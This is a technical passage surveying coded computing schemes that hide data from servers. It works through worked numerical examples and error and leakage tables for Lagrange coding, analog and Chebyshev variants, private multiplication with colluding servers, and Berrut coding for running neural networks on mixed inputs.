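The client has k data blocks X₁, …, X_k of equal size and draws t noise blocks. It chooses k + t distinct points β₁, …, β_{k+t} and forms the polynomial u of degree k + t − 1 that passes through the data blocks at the first k points and through the noise blocks at the other t. Lagrange's interpolation formula writes this polynomial as

u(z) = W₁l₁(z) + … + W_{k+t} l_{k+t}(z),

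where the W's are the data and noise blocks in order, and l_j is the polynomial that equals 1 at β_j and 0 at the other chosen points. Server i receives the share u(αᵢ), where αᵢ is a public point of its own.

Every server applies the same function f, a polynomial of degree D, to its share. The answers are values of f(u(z)), which has degree (k + t − 1)D, so the client needs

(k + t − 1)D + 1

answers to determine it. It then evaluates the polynomial at β₁, …, β_k and reads off f(X₁), …, f(X_k). In a finite field, each slow server that the client wants to tolerate requires one more server, and each server that returns a wrong answer requires two more.

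Yu and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, one noise block and the squaring function, modulo 11. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 5, at the points 1 and 2, and the noise is 10, at the point 3. The polynomial through these values is 7z² + 3z + 4. The server at point 4 receives 7 and returns 49, which is 5 modulo 11. The squared polynomial has degree 4, so five correct answers determine it, and with eight servers the client can tolerate one slow server and one wrong answer. The client then evaluates the squared polynomial at the input points and gets 3² = 9 at point 1, but 3 at point 2, because 5² = 25 is 3 modulo 11.

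With five blocks, t = 3 and D = 2, separate Shamir sharing takes 7 servers that each evaluate f five times, for a total of 35 evaluations. Lagrange coding takes 15 servers that each evaluate f once. Each server stores and computes a fifth as much, and the client draws 3 noise blocks instead of 15. However, the guarantee still covers only three colluding servers, now out of 15 instead of 7.

Yu and colleagues prove that this number of answers is the minimum for any scheme that encodes the data linearly, if f is linear in each of its inputs separately, as the product of a private weight matrix and a private input is. For other polynomials, the proof also assumes linear decoding. Choosing different points therefore cannot lower the recovery threshold, but over the real numbers the choice strongly affects accuracy and leakage.

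### Two circles

In the analog version, the points β_j are evenly spaced on a circle of radius β around zero, and the N servers are at the N-th roots of unity, on a circle of radius 1. The noise blocks have complex Gaussian entries of variance σ²/t, as in the analog version of Shamir's scheme. With this arrangement the Lagrange polynomials become

l_j(z) = (1 + z/β_j + (z/β_j)² + … + (z/β_j)^(k+t−1)) / (k + t).

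For k = 5 and t = 3, the eight points are 45 degrees apart. The data blocks are at 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees, and the noise blocks are at 225, 270 and 315. The polynomial u has degree 7. If f has degree 2, f(u(z)) has degree 14, so the client needs 15 answers and uses 15 servers, 24 degrees apart.

To decode, the client first calculates the 15 coefficients of f(u(z)) from the servers' answers. This does not magnify rounding errors, because the servers' evaluation points are a full set of roots of unity. The client then evaluates the polynomial at the five data points, which lie outside the servers' circle if β is greater than 1. This second step multiplies the error in the highest coefficient by β¹⁴, which is 3.8 for β = 1.1, 292 for β = 1.5 and 16,384 for β = 2.

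For a fixed σ, a smaller circle is more accurate but leaks more. If the radius β were 1, the first server would be at the same point as the first data block and receive that block in the clear. At β = 1.1, its share contains 0.73 times the first block, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.064σ. At β = 2, the block's weight is 0.25 and the noise is 0.13σ, so the noise is six times larger relative to the block. As the circle grows, every share approaches an even mixture of all eight blocks.

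Soleymani and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by computing XᵀX for a matrix X with 100 columns and standard normal entries, using 64-bit numbers, σ = 10⁶ and the 15 servers described above. The relative error rose from about 10⁻⁴·⁶ at β = 1.1 to about 10⁻¹·⁷ at β = 2, and was nearly the same whether X had 10,000 or 100,000 rows.

They did not report the leakage in this experiment, but it follows from the positions of the points. The most dangerous group of three servers is at 72, 96 and 120 degrees, close to the third data block and far from the noise blocks. The table gives this group's distinguishing advantage for a single entry of that block whose value is either −1 or 1.

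| Radius β | Relative error, 100,000 rows | Advantage of three colluding servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.000024 | 0.0043 |
| 1.5 | 0.00048 | 0.00077 |
| 1.8 | 0.0046 | 0.00037 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.00026 |

A client could also reduce the leakage by adding more noise. For a function of degree 2, using noise to divide the advantage by some factor multiplies the error by the square of that factor. Raising β from 1.1 to 1.5 divides the advantage by 5.5 and multiplies the error by 20, while achieving the same reduction with noise would multiply the error by 30. Raising β from 1.5 to 2 divides the advantage by 3 and multiplies the error by 39, while noise would multiply it by only 9. A radius β of about 1.5, which Soleymani and colleagues suggest based on their bounds, is therefore a sensible choice, and a client that wants more privacy should increase σ rather than β.

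Even at this radius, the colluding servers cancel most of the noise. When a single number is masked by noise a million times its size, one server gains an advantage of about 10⁻⁶. Here, three servers gain an advantage almost 700 times as large.

The paper's plots suggest a better trade-off than ordinary hardware can provide. For k = t = 4, data up to 10¹⁰ and noise of 10²³, they show an advantage of about 10⁻¹⁰ at β = 1.5 and an error bound of about 10⁻³. The error bound assumes 200 precision bits, but the 64-bit format has 52. The servers' answers contain squares of the noise, so they are around 10⁴⁶, and 52 bits leave a rounding error of about 10³⁰ in each. No entry of the true result can exceed 10²³, so the result would be lost. Software can emulate 200-bit arithmetic, but it is far slower than the processor's own floating-point operations.

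### When answers are missing

To tolerate one slow server in the example, the client uses 16 servers at the 16th roots of unity and decodes from the first 15 answers. This adds about 7% to the total work. It also raises the condition number above 1, so decoding becomes less accurate.

Decoding loses about b decimal digits of precision when the condition number is 10^b, as Ramamoorthy and Tang (2019) explain in *Numerically stable coded matrix computations via circulant and rotation matrix embeddings*. Their upper bound on the condition number grows roughly as N^(s+5.5) when the N servers' evaluation points lie on the unit circle and s of the servers are missing. With real evaluation points, the decoded results are already useless at around 30 points.

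Ramamoorthy and Tang note that their bound is pessimistic, and the exact condition number is easy to calculate when only a few servers are missing. With one server missing, the decoding matrix is, apart from a scale factor, a unitary matrix with one row and one column removed. Its condition number is exactly √N, which is 4 for 16 servers. With more servers missing, the condition number depends on which ones they are.

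| Slow servers tolerated | Servers in total | Condition number if the missing servers are neighbours | Decimal digits lost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 17 | 22 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 18 | 103 | 2.0 |

If the three missing servers are evenly spaced around the circle instead, the condition number is only 2.4. A client that expects certain machines to be slow together, perhaps because they share a network connection, should therefore not give them neighbouring points. At β = 1.5, the relative error is about 0.0005, and losing two digits of accuracy could raise it to 0.05.

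Fahim and Cadambe (2019), in *Numerically Stable Polynomially Coded Computing*, use Chebyshev points, which are real points that cluster towards the ends of an interval. They prove that the condition number then grows at most as N^(2s), where N is the number of servers and s is the number of stragglers. Borah, Harshan and Sharma (2026) build on this version in *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers*. The published bounds for Chebyshev points and for the analog scheme on the circle are both polynomial in N and exponential in s, and the bound for the circle is lower from six stragglers upwards. They therefore do not support the paper's reason for choosing Chebyshev points, which is that the condition number grows polynomially with s for these points but exponentially for the circle. A better argument for Chebyshev points is that the servers can use real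 arithmetic. Ramamoorthy and Tang estimate that complex points require about four times as much computation to multiply two matrices, and about twice as much to multiply a matrix by a vector.

All these schemes discard the work of slow servers. Zeng, Nan and Zhou (2023), in *Adaptive Privacy-Preserving Coded Computing With Hierarchical Task Partitioning*, divide the blocks into several sets and encode each separately. The servers work through the sets in the same order and return each answer as soon as they have it, so a slow server still contributes to the first sets. When a set has enough answers, the client tells the remaining servers to skip it. In simulations this reduced completion time by 20% to 47% compared with earlier schemes, including Lagrange coding. Their claim that uniformly distributed noise gives complete privacy cannot hold, because their evaluation points are cosines, which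 makes the shares real numbers, and no noise on the real line can hide the data completely.

### Suspected servers

A wrong answer does more damage than a missing one because the client does not know which answer to ignore. *Robust Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* (Borah and Harshan, 2025) adds error correction to the scheme on the circle. In exact arithmetic, correcting each wrong answer takes two extra servers, as in a finite field. If 15 answers are enough, a client with 31 servers can correct up to eight wrong ones.

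The client finds wrong answers by combining all the servers' answers in ways that would give zero if every server were honest. It uses the results to construct a polynomial whose roots are the dishonest servers' points. Rounding errors shift the roots slightly, so the client looks for the points where the polynomial is closest to zero. It may therefore mistake an honest server for a dishonest one if their points are next to each other.

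The result is usually a matrix, and each of its entries gives the client another polynomial of this kind. If the dishonest servers falsify every entry, all the polynomials have the same roots, and the client can average them to reduce the effect of rounding. In the experiments, averaging helped most when the number of dishonest servers was the largest that the code can correct. If colluding servers leave some entries correct, the polynomials have different roots and the client cannot simply average them. Borah and Harshan found that this does more harm than falsifying every entry.

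A client that has reason to distrust particular servers, for example because of their past behaviour, can choose which points to give them. Borah and Harshan tested this with 11 servers, including five suspects, two of which were dishonest. They obtained smaller errors when they spread the suspects around the circle than when they gave them consecutive points.

The 2026 paper considers suspects that may be curious, dishonest or both. Borah and colleagues work through a case with 21 servers, 12 of them suspects. Up to three suspects may collude and up to three may return wrong answers. The servers are at Chebyshev points, numbered from one end of the interval to the other, with position 11 at zero. The three data blocks are at 0.97, 0.71 and 0.26, and the three noise blocks are at the corresponding negative numbers. Leakage is lowest when the client gives the suspects position 4 and positions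 11 to 21. Eleven of the twelve are then at the midpoint or on the noise side, where their shares contain less of the data. To locate wrong answers reliably, the client should instead spread the suspects over the whole interval, for example at positions 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17 and 20. Each assignment does much worse on the other criterion.

Borah and colleagues propose minimising a weighted sum of the two measures with a greedy algorithm, which starts with the best small group of positions and adds one position at a time. The method's weakness is that the two measures have very different scales. The noise is 10¹³ times as large as the data, so the leakage term contains a factor of 10⁻²⁶, while the other term estimates a probability of error. At the highest level of rounding noise they tested, the algorithm chose the same positions for every weight on leakage from 0 to 0.8. A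 client would do better to set a limit on leakage and choose the most reliable assignment within that limit.

### Overflow in the finite-field version

Soleymani and colleagues repeated their matrix experiment with finite-field Lagrange coding, also using 64-bit numbers. They used primes of about 2²⁵, 2²⁶ and 2²⁸, since the product of two field elements has to fit into 64 bits. With each prime, the error rose abruptly once X had enough rows for the sums in XᵀX to overflow, though a larger prime allowed more rows. The analog scheme's error stayed almost constant over the whole range of row counts.

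The analog scheme also gains more accuracy from each additional bit. According to the paper's bounds, one more bit halves its error. For a function of degree 2, halving the finite-field scheme's rounding step takes six more bits, because there must be room for the product of two data values and a coefficient, and for the square of the prime.

Ramamoorthy and Tang give an example of how easily overflow occurs. They used published code for a finite-field scheme with the prime 65,537 to multiply two matrices of whole numbers from 0 to 30. Each entry of the product was a sum of 400 terms and could reach 360,000. The normalised error was 0.77, so the output was practically worthless.

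A larger prime prevents such failures. Ramamoorthy and Tang calculate that 64-bit integers can hold sums of 100,000 products if the entries are no larger than 10⁷. That allows seven digits per entry, about as many as 32-bit floating point. The servers would have to multiply 64-bit numbers modulo a 64-bit prime, which is slower than ordinary multiplication. Ramamoorthy and Tang also object that the range keeps growing in a deep network, because each layer's output is the next layer's input. This is a problem if the servers compute several layers without interruption, but a client that receives the result of every layer can scale it down.

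### Why a deep network takes more than one round

If the nonlinear function is squaring, the degree doubles at every layer and reaches 2^L after L layers. If the servers compute all the layers without the client, the recovery threshold is therefore (k + t − 1)·2^L + 1. The answers also grow, roughly as the noise raised to the power 2^L. The last column of the table gives the ratio of noise to data at which the 64-bit format has no correct digits left.

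| Layers | Degree | Answers needed for k = 5, t = 3 | Noise ratio that leaves no digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 67,000,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 29 | 8,200 |
| 3 | 8 | 57 | 90 |
| 4 | 16 | 113 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7,169 | 1.04 |

Precision becomes inadequate long before the number of servers becomes impractical. With four layers, the client could find 113 servers but could only add noise a few times larger than the data, which hides very little. With six layers and noise of 10⁶, the answers would be around 10³⁸⁴, which exceeds the largest 64-bit floating-point number, about 1.8·10³⁰⁸.

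Yu and colleagues proved that no linear code can do better when the same computation must be exact. *Berrut Approximated Coded Computing* instead accepts approximate results and has no fixed recovery threshold. Alternatively, the servers can exchange messages after each multiplication to bring the degree back down. The classical protocol of Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson does this, so 2t + 1 servers are enough for any degree, but the number of communication rounds grows at least with the logarithm of the degree.

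The third option is for the servers to send their results back to the client after every layer. With open weights, the servers compute only the matrix product, which has degree 1, so k + t answers are enough however deep the network is. In the example, that is eight answers. At β = 1.5 and a noise ratio of 10⁶, masking loses six of the nearly 16 decimal digits and decoding loses a little more than one, which leaves about eight before counting rounding errors in long sums.

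Communication is the client's main burden. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the client sends each of the eight servers 4,096 complex numbers of 16 bytes each and receives as many back. That is about 105 kilobytes in each direction for each of the five inputs. Thirty-two such layers require 3.4 megabytes per input in each direction and 32 round trips. If a round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the client spends 0.64 seconds waiting for the network. The arithmetic is a smaller burden, because encoding and decoding take roughly 80 real multiplications per entry, while the servers save the client 4,096 per entry.

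An experiment by Yu and colleagues shows when the extra rounds matter. They trained a linear regression on 40 Amazon servers, without privacy, and compared Lagrange coding with a method that splits each training step into two matrix–vector products and returns to the client between them. Both methods took about the same time on a data matrix with 8,000 rows and 7,000 columns. With 160,000 rows and 500 columns, Lagrange coding was up to 12.65 times faster, because the other method had to send an intermediate vector of length 160,000 through the client to obtain a final vector of length 500. In a network whose layers all have similar widths, the intermediate results are no larger than the final one, so the slowdown from returning to the client should be closer to that in the first case, apart from the delay of each round trip.

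Returning to the client also gives the servers more information, since they receive a new noisy view of the computation at every layer. The bounds on mutual-information leakage add up, so 32 layers with the same noise ratio can leak up to 32 times as many bits as one layer. The corresponding bound on the advantage rises by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. Increasing the noise by that factor would compensate, and the client would lose less than one decimal digit of precision.

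## Multiplying private numbers when most servers may collude

With either Shamir's scheme or Lagrange coding, a client needs at least 2t + 1 servers to multiply two secret numbers when up to t servers may collude. Neither method works with three servers if two may collude. Cadambe and colleagues calculate the best trade-off between accuracy and privacy with t + 1 to 2t servers, where a client cannot have both exact products and perfect privacy. In inference, this trade-off arises only when the weights are private, because with open weights t + 1 servers already give the exact result.

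In their model, the secrets A and B are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each server receives a noisy copy of A and a noisy copy of B and returns their product, and the client takes a weighted sum of the answers. A client that ignored the servers and always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of exactly 1, which serves as a baseline for the error of the result.

The colluding servers can also take weighted sums. The best one gives them the secret plus some remaining noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, is the variance of the secret divided by the variance of that noise. If they estimate the secret from this sum, their mean squared error is 1/(1 + SNR). The smallest error the client can achieve in the product is

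1/(1 + SNR)².

The client's mean squared error is therefore the square of the colluders', with each measured as a fraction of the variance of the number being estimated. If the client's error on the product is 1%, the colluders can estimate each secret with an error of 10%. The client is then typically off by 10% of the product's standard deviation, and the colluders by 32% of the secret's.

The formula does not contain the number of servers. If ten servers may collude, a client can get the same accuracy with 11 servers as with 20, and it can get the exact product with 21. With only ten servers, the client's error would be at least 1/(1 + SNR), so adding an eleventh greatly reduces the error.

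### Three layers of noise

The scheme that reaches this limit uses noise of three very different sizes. For three servers, two of which may collude, the client picks a small number h and sends these shares of A:

- server 1: A + R + hR′ + h^1.5·R
- server 2: A + R − hR′ + h^1.5·R
- server 3: A + R

R is the main noise, and R′ is independent noise with variance 1. R appears again in the smallest layer, and the middle layer is there to hide this repetition. The shares of B have the same form, with noise S and S′.

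For example, let A = 1.2 and B = −0.5, so the true product is −0.6. The client chooses h = 0.01 and main noise of variance 1, and draws R = 0.8, R′ = 0.5, S = 1.1 and S′ = −1.

| Server | Share of A | Share of B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0058 | 0.5911 | 1.185628 |
| 2 | 1.9958 | 0.6111 | 1.219633 |
| 3 | 2.0000 | 0.6000 | 1.200000 |

If servers 1 and 2 collude, they can average their shares of A to remove the middle layer. The average is 2.0008, which is A + 1.001R, and it gives them no more information than server 3 has alone.

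Servers 1 and 3 are more dangerous. Their shares differ by 0.0058, of which 0.0008 is the smallest layer. If they knew that part, they could divide it by 0.001 to get R and subtract R from server 3's share, but they cannot separate it from the 0.005 that comes from R′. Their two shares are equivalent to the pair A + R and R′ − √h·A. When R′ has a Laplace distribution, the second number adds at most √(2h) to the differential privacy parameter ε. This bound is 0.14 in the example and would be 0.014 for h = 0.0001.

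The client has all three products. It averages the first two, which cancels the middle layer except for a term of size h², then subtracts the third and divides by h^1.5. The result is 2.63. As h shrinks, this number approaches Y in the following pair, where X is server 3's answer:

X = AB + (AS + BR) + RS

Y = (AS + BR) + 2RS

Subtracting Y from X removes the mixed terms and leaves AB − RS. The client gets a better estimate by shrinking both numbers and computing a(2 − a)X − aY, where a = 1/(1 + σ²) and σ² is the variance of the main noise. In the example, a is ½ and the estimate is 0.75·1.2 − 0.5·2.63 = −0.42. With server 3's answer alone, the client could only have rescaled 1.2, and its best estimate would have been +0.3.

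Cadambe and colleagues explain the optimal error geometrically in a 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Two Multiplicands*. The colluders' best estimates of the secrets are A + E and B + F, where E and F are the errors. The product of these estimates is the area of a rectangle made up of AB, AF, EB and EF. The client uses its second number to cancel AF and EB, which leaves AB − EF. Since E and F are independent and each has variance 1/(1 + SNR), EF has variance 1/(1 + SNR)².

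### Why a fourth server does not help

In the proof that no scheme can do better, the servers are divided into two groups of at most t, which is possible when there are at most 2t servers. Let F be the error in the second group's best estimate of B from a weighted sum of its shares. Privacy requires the variance of F to be at least 1/(1 + SNR). The error of a best linear estimate is uncorrelated with the data it uses, so F is uncorrelated with every share of B in the second group.

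Now multiply the client's error by F and average over B and its noise. The second group's products drop out, because their B-factors are uncorrelated with F. Only a weighted sum of the first group's shares of A remains, minus A times the variance of F. The first group cannot match A with an error below 1/(1 + SNR), so the mean square of this remainder is at least Var(F)²/(1 + SNR). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is also at most the client's mean squared error times Var(F). Dividing by Var(F) gives

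client's error ≥ Var(F)/(1 + SNR) ≥ 1/(1 + SNR)².

With 2t + 1 servers, one of the groups would have t + 1 members, and the privacy guarantee does not cover a group of that size.

The proof assumes that the client combines the answers linearly and does not use the values of the noise. A client that made the shares itself knows these values, and for a single product it could subtract the noise terms. For a layer, however, computing those terms would take as much work as the multiplication itself.

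### The price in ε

To state the trade-off in terms of ε, the client needs to know the least noise that achieves a given ε. Gaussian noise has no finite ε, and Laplace noise needs a variance of 2/ε² if ε applies to secrets one unit apart. Geng and Viswanath (2012), in *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, found the distribution with the smallest variance for a given ε, which they call the staircase mechanism. Moving away from zero, its density is flat except for drops by a factor of e^ε, spaced one unit apart. Each drop is the largest change that differential privacy allows over a distance of one unit. For ε = 1, the density is 0.50 up to a distance of 0.42 from zero, 0.18 from there to 1.42, and 0.07 from there to 2.42.

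With b = e^(−ε), the minimum variance is

σ² = (2^(−2/3)·b^(2/3)·(1 + b)^(2/3) + b) / (1 − b)².

For ε = 1 this minimum is 1.92, slightly less than the 2 that Laplace noise needs. Cadambe and colleagues give a different formula for it, which yields about 4. That cannot be the minimum, because Laplace noise needs less.

For secrets of variance 1, the SNR is 1/σ², so each ε has a smallest possible error. The last column of the table, which follows from the definition of ε, gives the colluders' best possible chance of guessing which of two equally likely secrets, one unit apart, the client shared.

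| ε per number | Minimum noise variance | Client's mean squared error | Colluders' chance of a correct guess, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 99% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 79% | 62% |
| 1 | 1.92 | 43% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 8.8% | 88% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.8% | 95% |
| 3.4 | 0.11 | 0.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.08% | 99% |

No row has both strong privacy and a small error. At ε = 1, a common target in differential privacy, the error is 43% of the product's variance. Reducing the error to 1% requires an ε of about 3.4, and the colluders may then be able to distinguish two secrets that differ by one standard deviation almost every time.

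The choice of unit makes the results in the table look better than they are. If ε has to hold for any two values the data can take, the client must scale the data to an interval of length 1, where the variance is at most ¼. An error of 1% then requires an ε of at least 5.1.

The layered scheme is still much more accurate than one with simpler noise. If the client gave each of the three servers independent staircase noise, the ε values of two colluders would add, so each server could have only half the total ε. The error would then be 96% instead of 43% at ε = 1, and 35% instead of 0.9% at ε = 3.4. The layered scheme also outperforms complex-valued Shamir sharing with three servers in the plots of Cadambe and colleagues, though they leave open whether other evaluation points and noise distributions could make Shamir's scheme optimal.

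With 2t + 1 servers, rounding is the only source of error. In 64-bit arithmetic, the noise can then be about two million times as large as the data and the product still has three correct digits. With 2t servers or fewer, keeping three correct digits limits the noise to about 3% of the data's standard deviation, which corresponds to an ε of about 9.8. A client with private weights should therefore add servers if it can find any that are independent of the others.

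### Finite precision

The scheme reaches the optimal error only as h goes to zero, which pushes the useful information into later and later digits of the answers. Let q be the amount by which the client's error may exceed the optimum. Cadambe and colleagues calculate that each server then needs about 1.5·log₂(1/q) bits of precision, while each server in the exact scheme, which uses 2t + 1 servers, needs about 0.5·log₂(1/q) bits to bring the error down to q. For q = 10⁻⁶, that is about 30 bits per server instead of 10. With t = 2, three servers need about 90 bits in total and the exact scheme's five servers need about 50, so the scheme with fewer servers needs more bits overall.

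The factor of 1.5 comes from dividing by the size of the smallest layer. That size has to be roughly proportional to q, so the division magnifies rounding errors by about 1/q and their mean square by about 1/q². To keep the magnified mean square below q, the mean squared rounding error must be below q³. With M bits it is around 2^(−2M), so M must be greater than about 1.5 log₂(1/q).

For two or more colluders, the proof that a factor of 1.5 is enough contains a mistake. It uses layers of size h and h^1.5, as in the example above, but the leftover term in R′S′ then adds an error proportional to h, which is more than the proof allows. With these layers, the servers need about 2·log₂(1/q) bits. A smaller middle layer restores the factor of 1.5 but hides the smallest layer less well. If the smallest layer is 10⁻⁶, this change raises the extra leakage in ε from 0.014 to 0.045.

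Precision is only a minor problem in 64-bit arithmetic. With h set to 0.0001, the client loses six of nearly 16 decimal digits. But in 16-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers just above 2 are at least 0.002 apart, so a layer of size 10⁻⁶ would be rounded away as soon as the client stored the share.

Larger groups of colluders are harder to handle. Cadambe and colleagues simulated the scheme for t = 3 and t = 4 with an intended SNR of 1. Even with a smallest layer of 1/10,000, they found a gap of about 4.5 between (1 + SNR)² and the corresponding measure of the client's accuracy. This gap is larger than 4, the intended value of (1 + SNR)², so the colluders must have learned more than intended. The middle layer was only about nine times as large as the smallest one, probably too small to hide it. Cadambe and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the gap, and the best layer sizes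 for a given precision are an open question.

### Missing and wrong answers

In the example, the client cannot do without server 3, the only one whose share has a single layer. If that server fails or lies, the client can no longer isolate the smallest layer. Hu and Cadambe (2025), in *Differentially Private Secure Multiplication with Erasures and Adversaries*, remove this weak point by treating all servers alike. They put the layers into the coefficients of a polynomial,

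p(z) = (A + R₁) + (1/n)·(R₂z + … + R_t z^(t−1)) + n^(−1.5)·R₁z^t,

and give each server the value at its own point. Here n is a large number, and 1/n plays the part of h.

Recovering the product of two such polynomials exactly would take 2t + 1 answers. But the product's coefficients above degree t are all of size 1/n² or smaller, so the client can ignore them and treat the product as a polynomial of degree t, which takes only t + 1 answers to recover. As in ordinary Shamir sharing, each missing answer then requires one more server and each wrong answer requires two more. The error still approaches the same optimum.

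The client finds wrong answers much as in Borah and Harshan's method, but the ignored coefficients make the search less precise, so the client can miss a small error from a server. Hu and Cadambe show that these missed errors hardly affect the result, because the client can detect any error large enough to do harm.

The simulation used 16 servers, five of which could collude, with two answers missing and two wrong. The detection rate approached 100% as n grew, and it rose faster when the errors were larger. The simulation used only one server fewer than the 17 that exact multiplication would need, and it did not test the scheme at the 12-server minimum the theorem sets for this case.

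### More than two factors

*Beyond Two Multiplicands* extends the theory to products of M secret numbers. Computing the exact product in a single round requires Mt + 1 servers, where t is the number of servers that may collude. With (M − 1)t + 1 to Mt servers, the optimal error is 1/(1 + SNR)^M. For three factors and two colluders, the exact product requires seven servers, while five or six give an error of 1/(1 + SNR)³. The client cancels every term except the product of the secrets and the product of the colluders' three errors. The proof of optimality divides the servers into M groups instead of two.

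With fewer servers, the optimal error is only partly known. For three factors and two colluders, the same lower bound applies to three or four servers, but no known scheme reaches it. For t + 1 servers and more than t + 1 factors, the paper proves upper and lower bounds that differ. For example, with two servers, one possible colluder and three factors, the optimal error at an SNR of 1 is between 37.5% and 50%.

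The two bounds meet as ε goes to zero, where both approach 100%, the error of a client that always answers zero. They are far apart where the answer might be useful. For example, at an SNR of 9, which gives an error of 1% for two factors, the optimal error for two servers multiplying ten factors is between 6% and 26%.

### From one product to a layer

A layer with private weights requires many such products. Cadambe and colleagues prove that if the client applies the scheme separately to every entry of two matrices, and the entries of at least one matrix are uncorrelated, each entry of the result has the same relative error as a single product. In a sum of 4,096 uncorrelated products, the true terms partly cancel just as the noise terms do, so adding more terms does not reduce the relative error. In a real network, many of the true terms may reinforce one another, which would make the relative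 error smaller. The optimal trade-off for correlated data is an open question.

The privacy guarantee carries over less well, because ε still refers to a single entry. For two inputs that differ by one unit in each of 4,096 entries, an ε of 3.4 per entry adds up to about 14,000. If the client wanted a total of 1, each entry would need noise with a variance of about 34 million, and the client's error would be within one part in ten million of 100%. At a product error of 1%, the colluders hold a copy of the whole input in which the noise is only a third as large as the data. If the input were a photograph, they would probably recognise it.

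Correlated noise might improve on this, since adding noise to each entry independently need not be optimal. In a sequel with the same main title, Geng and Viswanath (2013) show that the best noise for a pair of numbers is correlated when error is measured as the sum of the absolute errors, and they conjecture a similar result for longer vectors. The gain is largest when ε is large. For small ε, which means strong privacy, independent Laplace noise is already close to optimal, so correlation is unlikely to reduce the error much.

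The theorems describe the error of products, but they do not show how often a network's final answer changes, which is the most important quantity. A network may correct some of these errors or amplify them. If each of 32 layers added an independent error of 1% of the variance, and later layers left it unchanged in size, the accumulated error would be about 32% of the variance. The theory also does not cover non-polynomial functions, so the client would still have to apply them itself.

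All these limits apply to servers that answer once without talking to each other. If the servers can exchange messages, even two of them can multiply secret numbers exactly, using random numbers that someone prepared in advance. Cadambe and colleagues mention this method, known as Beaver triples, but consider the preparation too demanding for many settings.

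## Berrut coding: running a whole network on mixed inputs

With the schemes described so far, the servers can only evaluate polynomials, so the client has to apply the nonlinear function itself after every layer. Berrut coding removes this restriction but gives only approximate results. The client mixes several inputs in different proportions, and each server runs the entire network on one mixture as if it were an ordinary input. The client then interpolates between the outputs to estimate what the network would have returned for each original input. This takes one round trip, however many layers the network has. *Berrut Approximated Coded Computing* (Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali, 2020) proposed the method to cope with slow servers. The original method does not protect privacy, but later versions add masking noise.

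### Berrut's formula

Jean-Paul Berrut published the interpolation formula in 1988. Given the values f₀, …, f_n at real points z₀ > z₁ > … > z_n, it defines the curve

r(z) = w₀(z)f₀ + … + w_n(z)f_n, with wᵢ(z) = [(−1)^i/(z − zᵢ)] / Σⱼ [(−1)^j/(z − zⱼ)].

Near zᵢ, the term with z − zᵢ in its denominator outweighs all the others, so wᵢ approaches 1 and the curve passes through fᵢ. The signs alternate from each point to the next, so the sum in the denominator is never zero and the curve stays finite.

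To encode k inputs, the client assigns each one to a point cos((2j+1)π/(2k)), for j = 0, …, k − 1, and uses the formula to form a curve u(z) through them. Each of the N servers also has a point, zᵢ = cos(iπ/(N−1)) for i = 0, …, N − 1. Server i receives u(zᵢ) and returns f(u(zᵢ)), where f is the whole network. The client then applies the formula to the answers and evaluates the resulting curve at the input points.

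Suppose the network is a single neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero, the inputs are 3 and −1, and there are four servers. The input points are 0.707 and −0.707. With only two inputs, the curve u is the straight line 1 + 2.83z.

| Server's point | Mixture | Output | Weight for first input | Weight for second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 | 3.83 | 0.427 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 0.604 | −0.104 |
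| −0.5 | −0.41 | 0 | −0.104 | 0.604 |
| −1 | −1.83 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.427 |

With four servers, the weighted sums are 3.09 and 0.03, while the correct outputs are 3 and 0. Six servers would give 2.97 and −0.20, so more servers do not improve every output. If there are four servers and the one at 0.5 does not answer, the client applies the formula to the other three points and gets 3.57 and −0.29.

### Interpolation error and missing servers

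These are interpolation errors, which arise because the curve f(u(z)) bends in ways that Berrut's formula does not reproduce. They would remain even if the computers had unlimited precision, and the client can reduce them only by using more servers or a smoother curve. Rounding error is a minor problem here. For the first input, the absolute values of the four weights add up to 1.21, so decoding magnifies rounding errors in the answers by a factor of at most 1.21. Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali prove that this factor grows only logarithmically with the number of servers, as long as the number of missing servers stays fixed.

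They also bound the interpolation error. Let g(z) = f(u(z)), let s be the number of missing servers, and let R = (s+1)(s+3)π²/4. If g has a continuous second derivative and the number of answers is even, then

error ≤ 2(1 + R) · sin((s+1)π/(2(N−1))) · max|g″|.

For large N, this error bound is about 26/N times the largest second derivative when every server answers, and about 130/N times when one is missing. If the number of answers is odd, the bound uses the sum of the largest first and second derivatives instead of the second alone.

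The extra term matters because, with an odd number of answers, the formula does not reproduce even straight lines. If the network in the three-answer example returned its input unchanged, the formula would give 3.77 for the first input instead of 3, whereas with four answers it would give exactly 3.

Berrut coding has no fixed recovery threshold because its formula gives an estimate from any set of answers, though the estimate gets worse as answers go missing. Lagrange coding would need at least 476 answers to evaluate a polynomial of degree 25 on 20 inputs. Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali simulated this case with 500 servers, and Berrut coding still gave reasonable estimates with fewer than 476 answers. They also approximated x·sin x, which is not a polynomial, for 20 inputs with 20 of 60 servers missing.

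The servers need the network's weights to evaluate f, so the weights are not hidden from them. A client could instead treat the weights as another secret input and send each server a masked copy of the model, but every layer would then run with the wrong weights. In the one experiment with masked weights, accuracy falls quickly as the noise grows.

### Noise points

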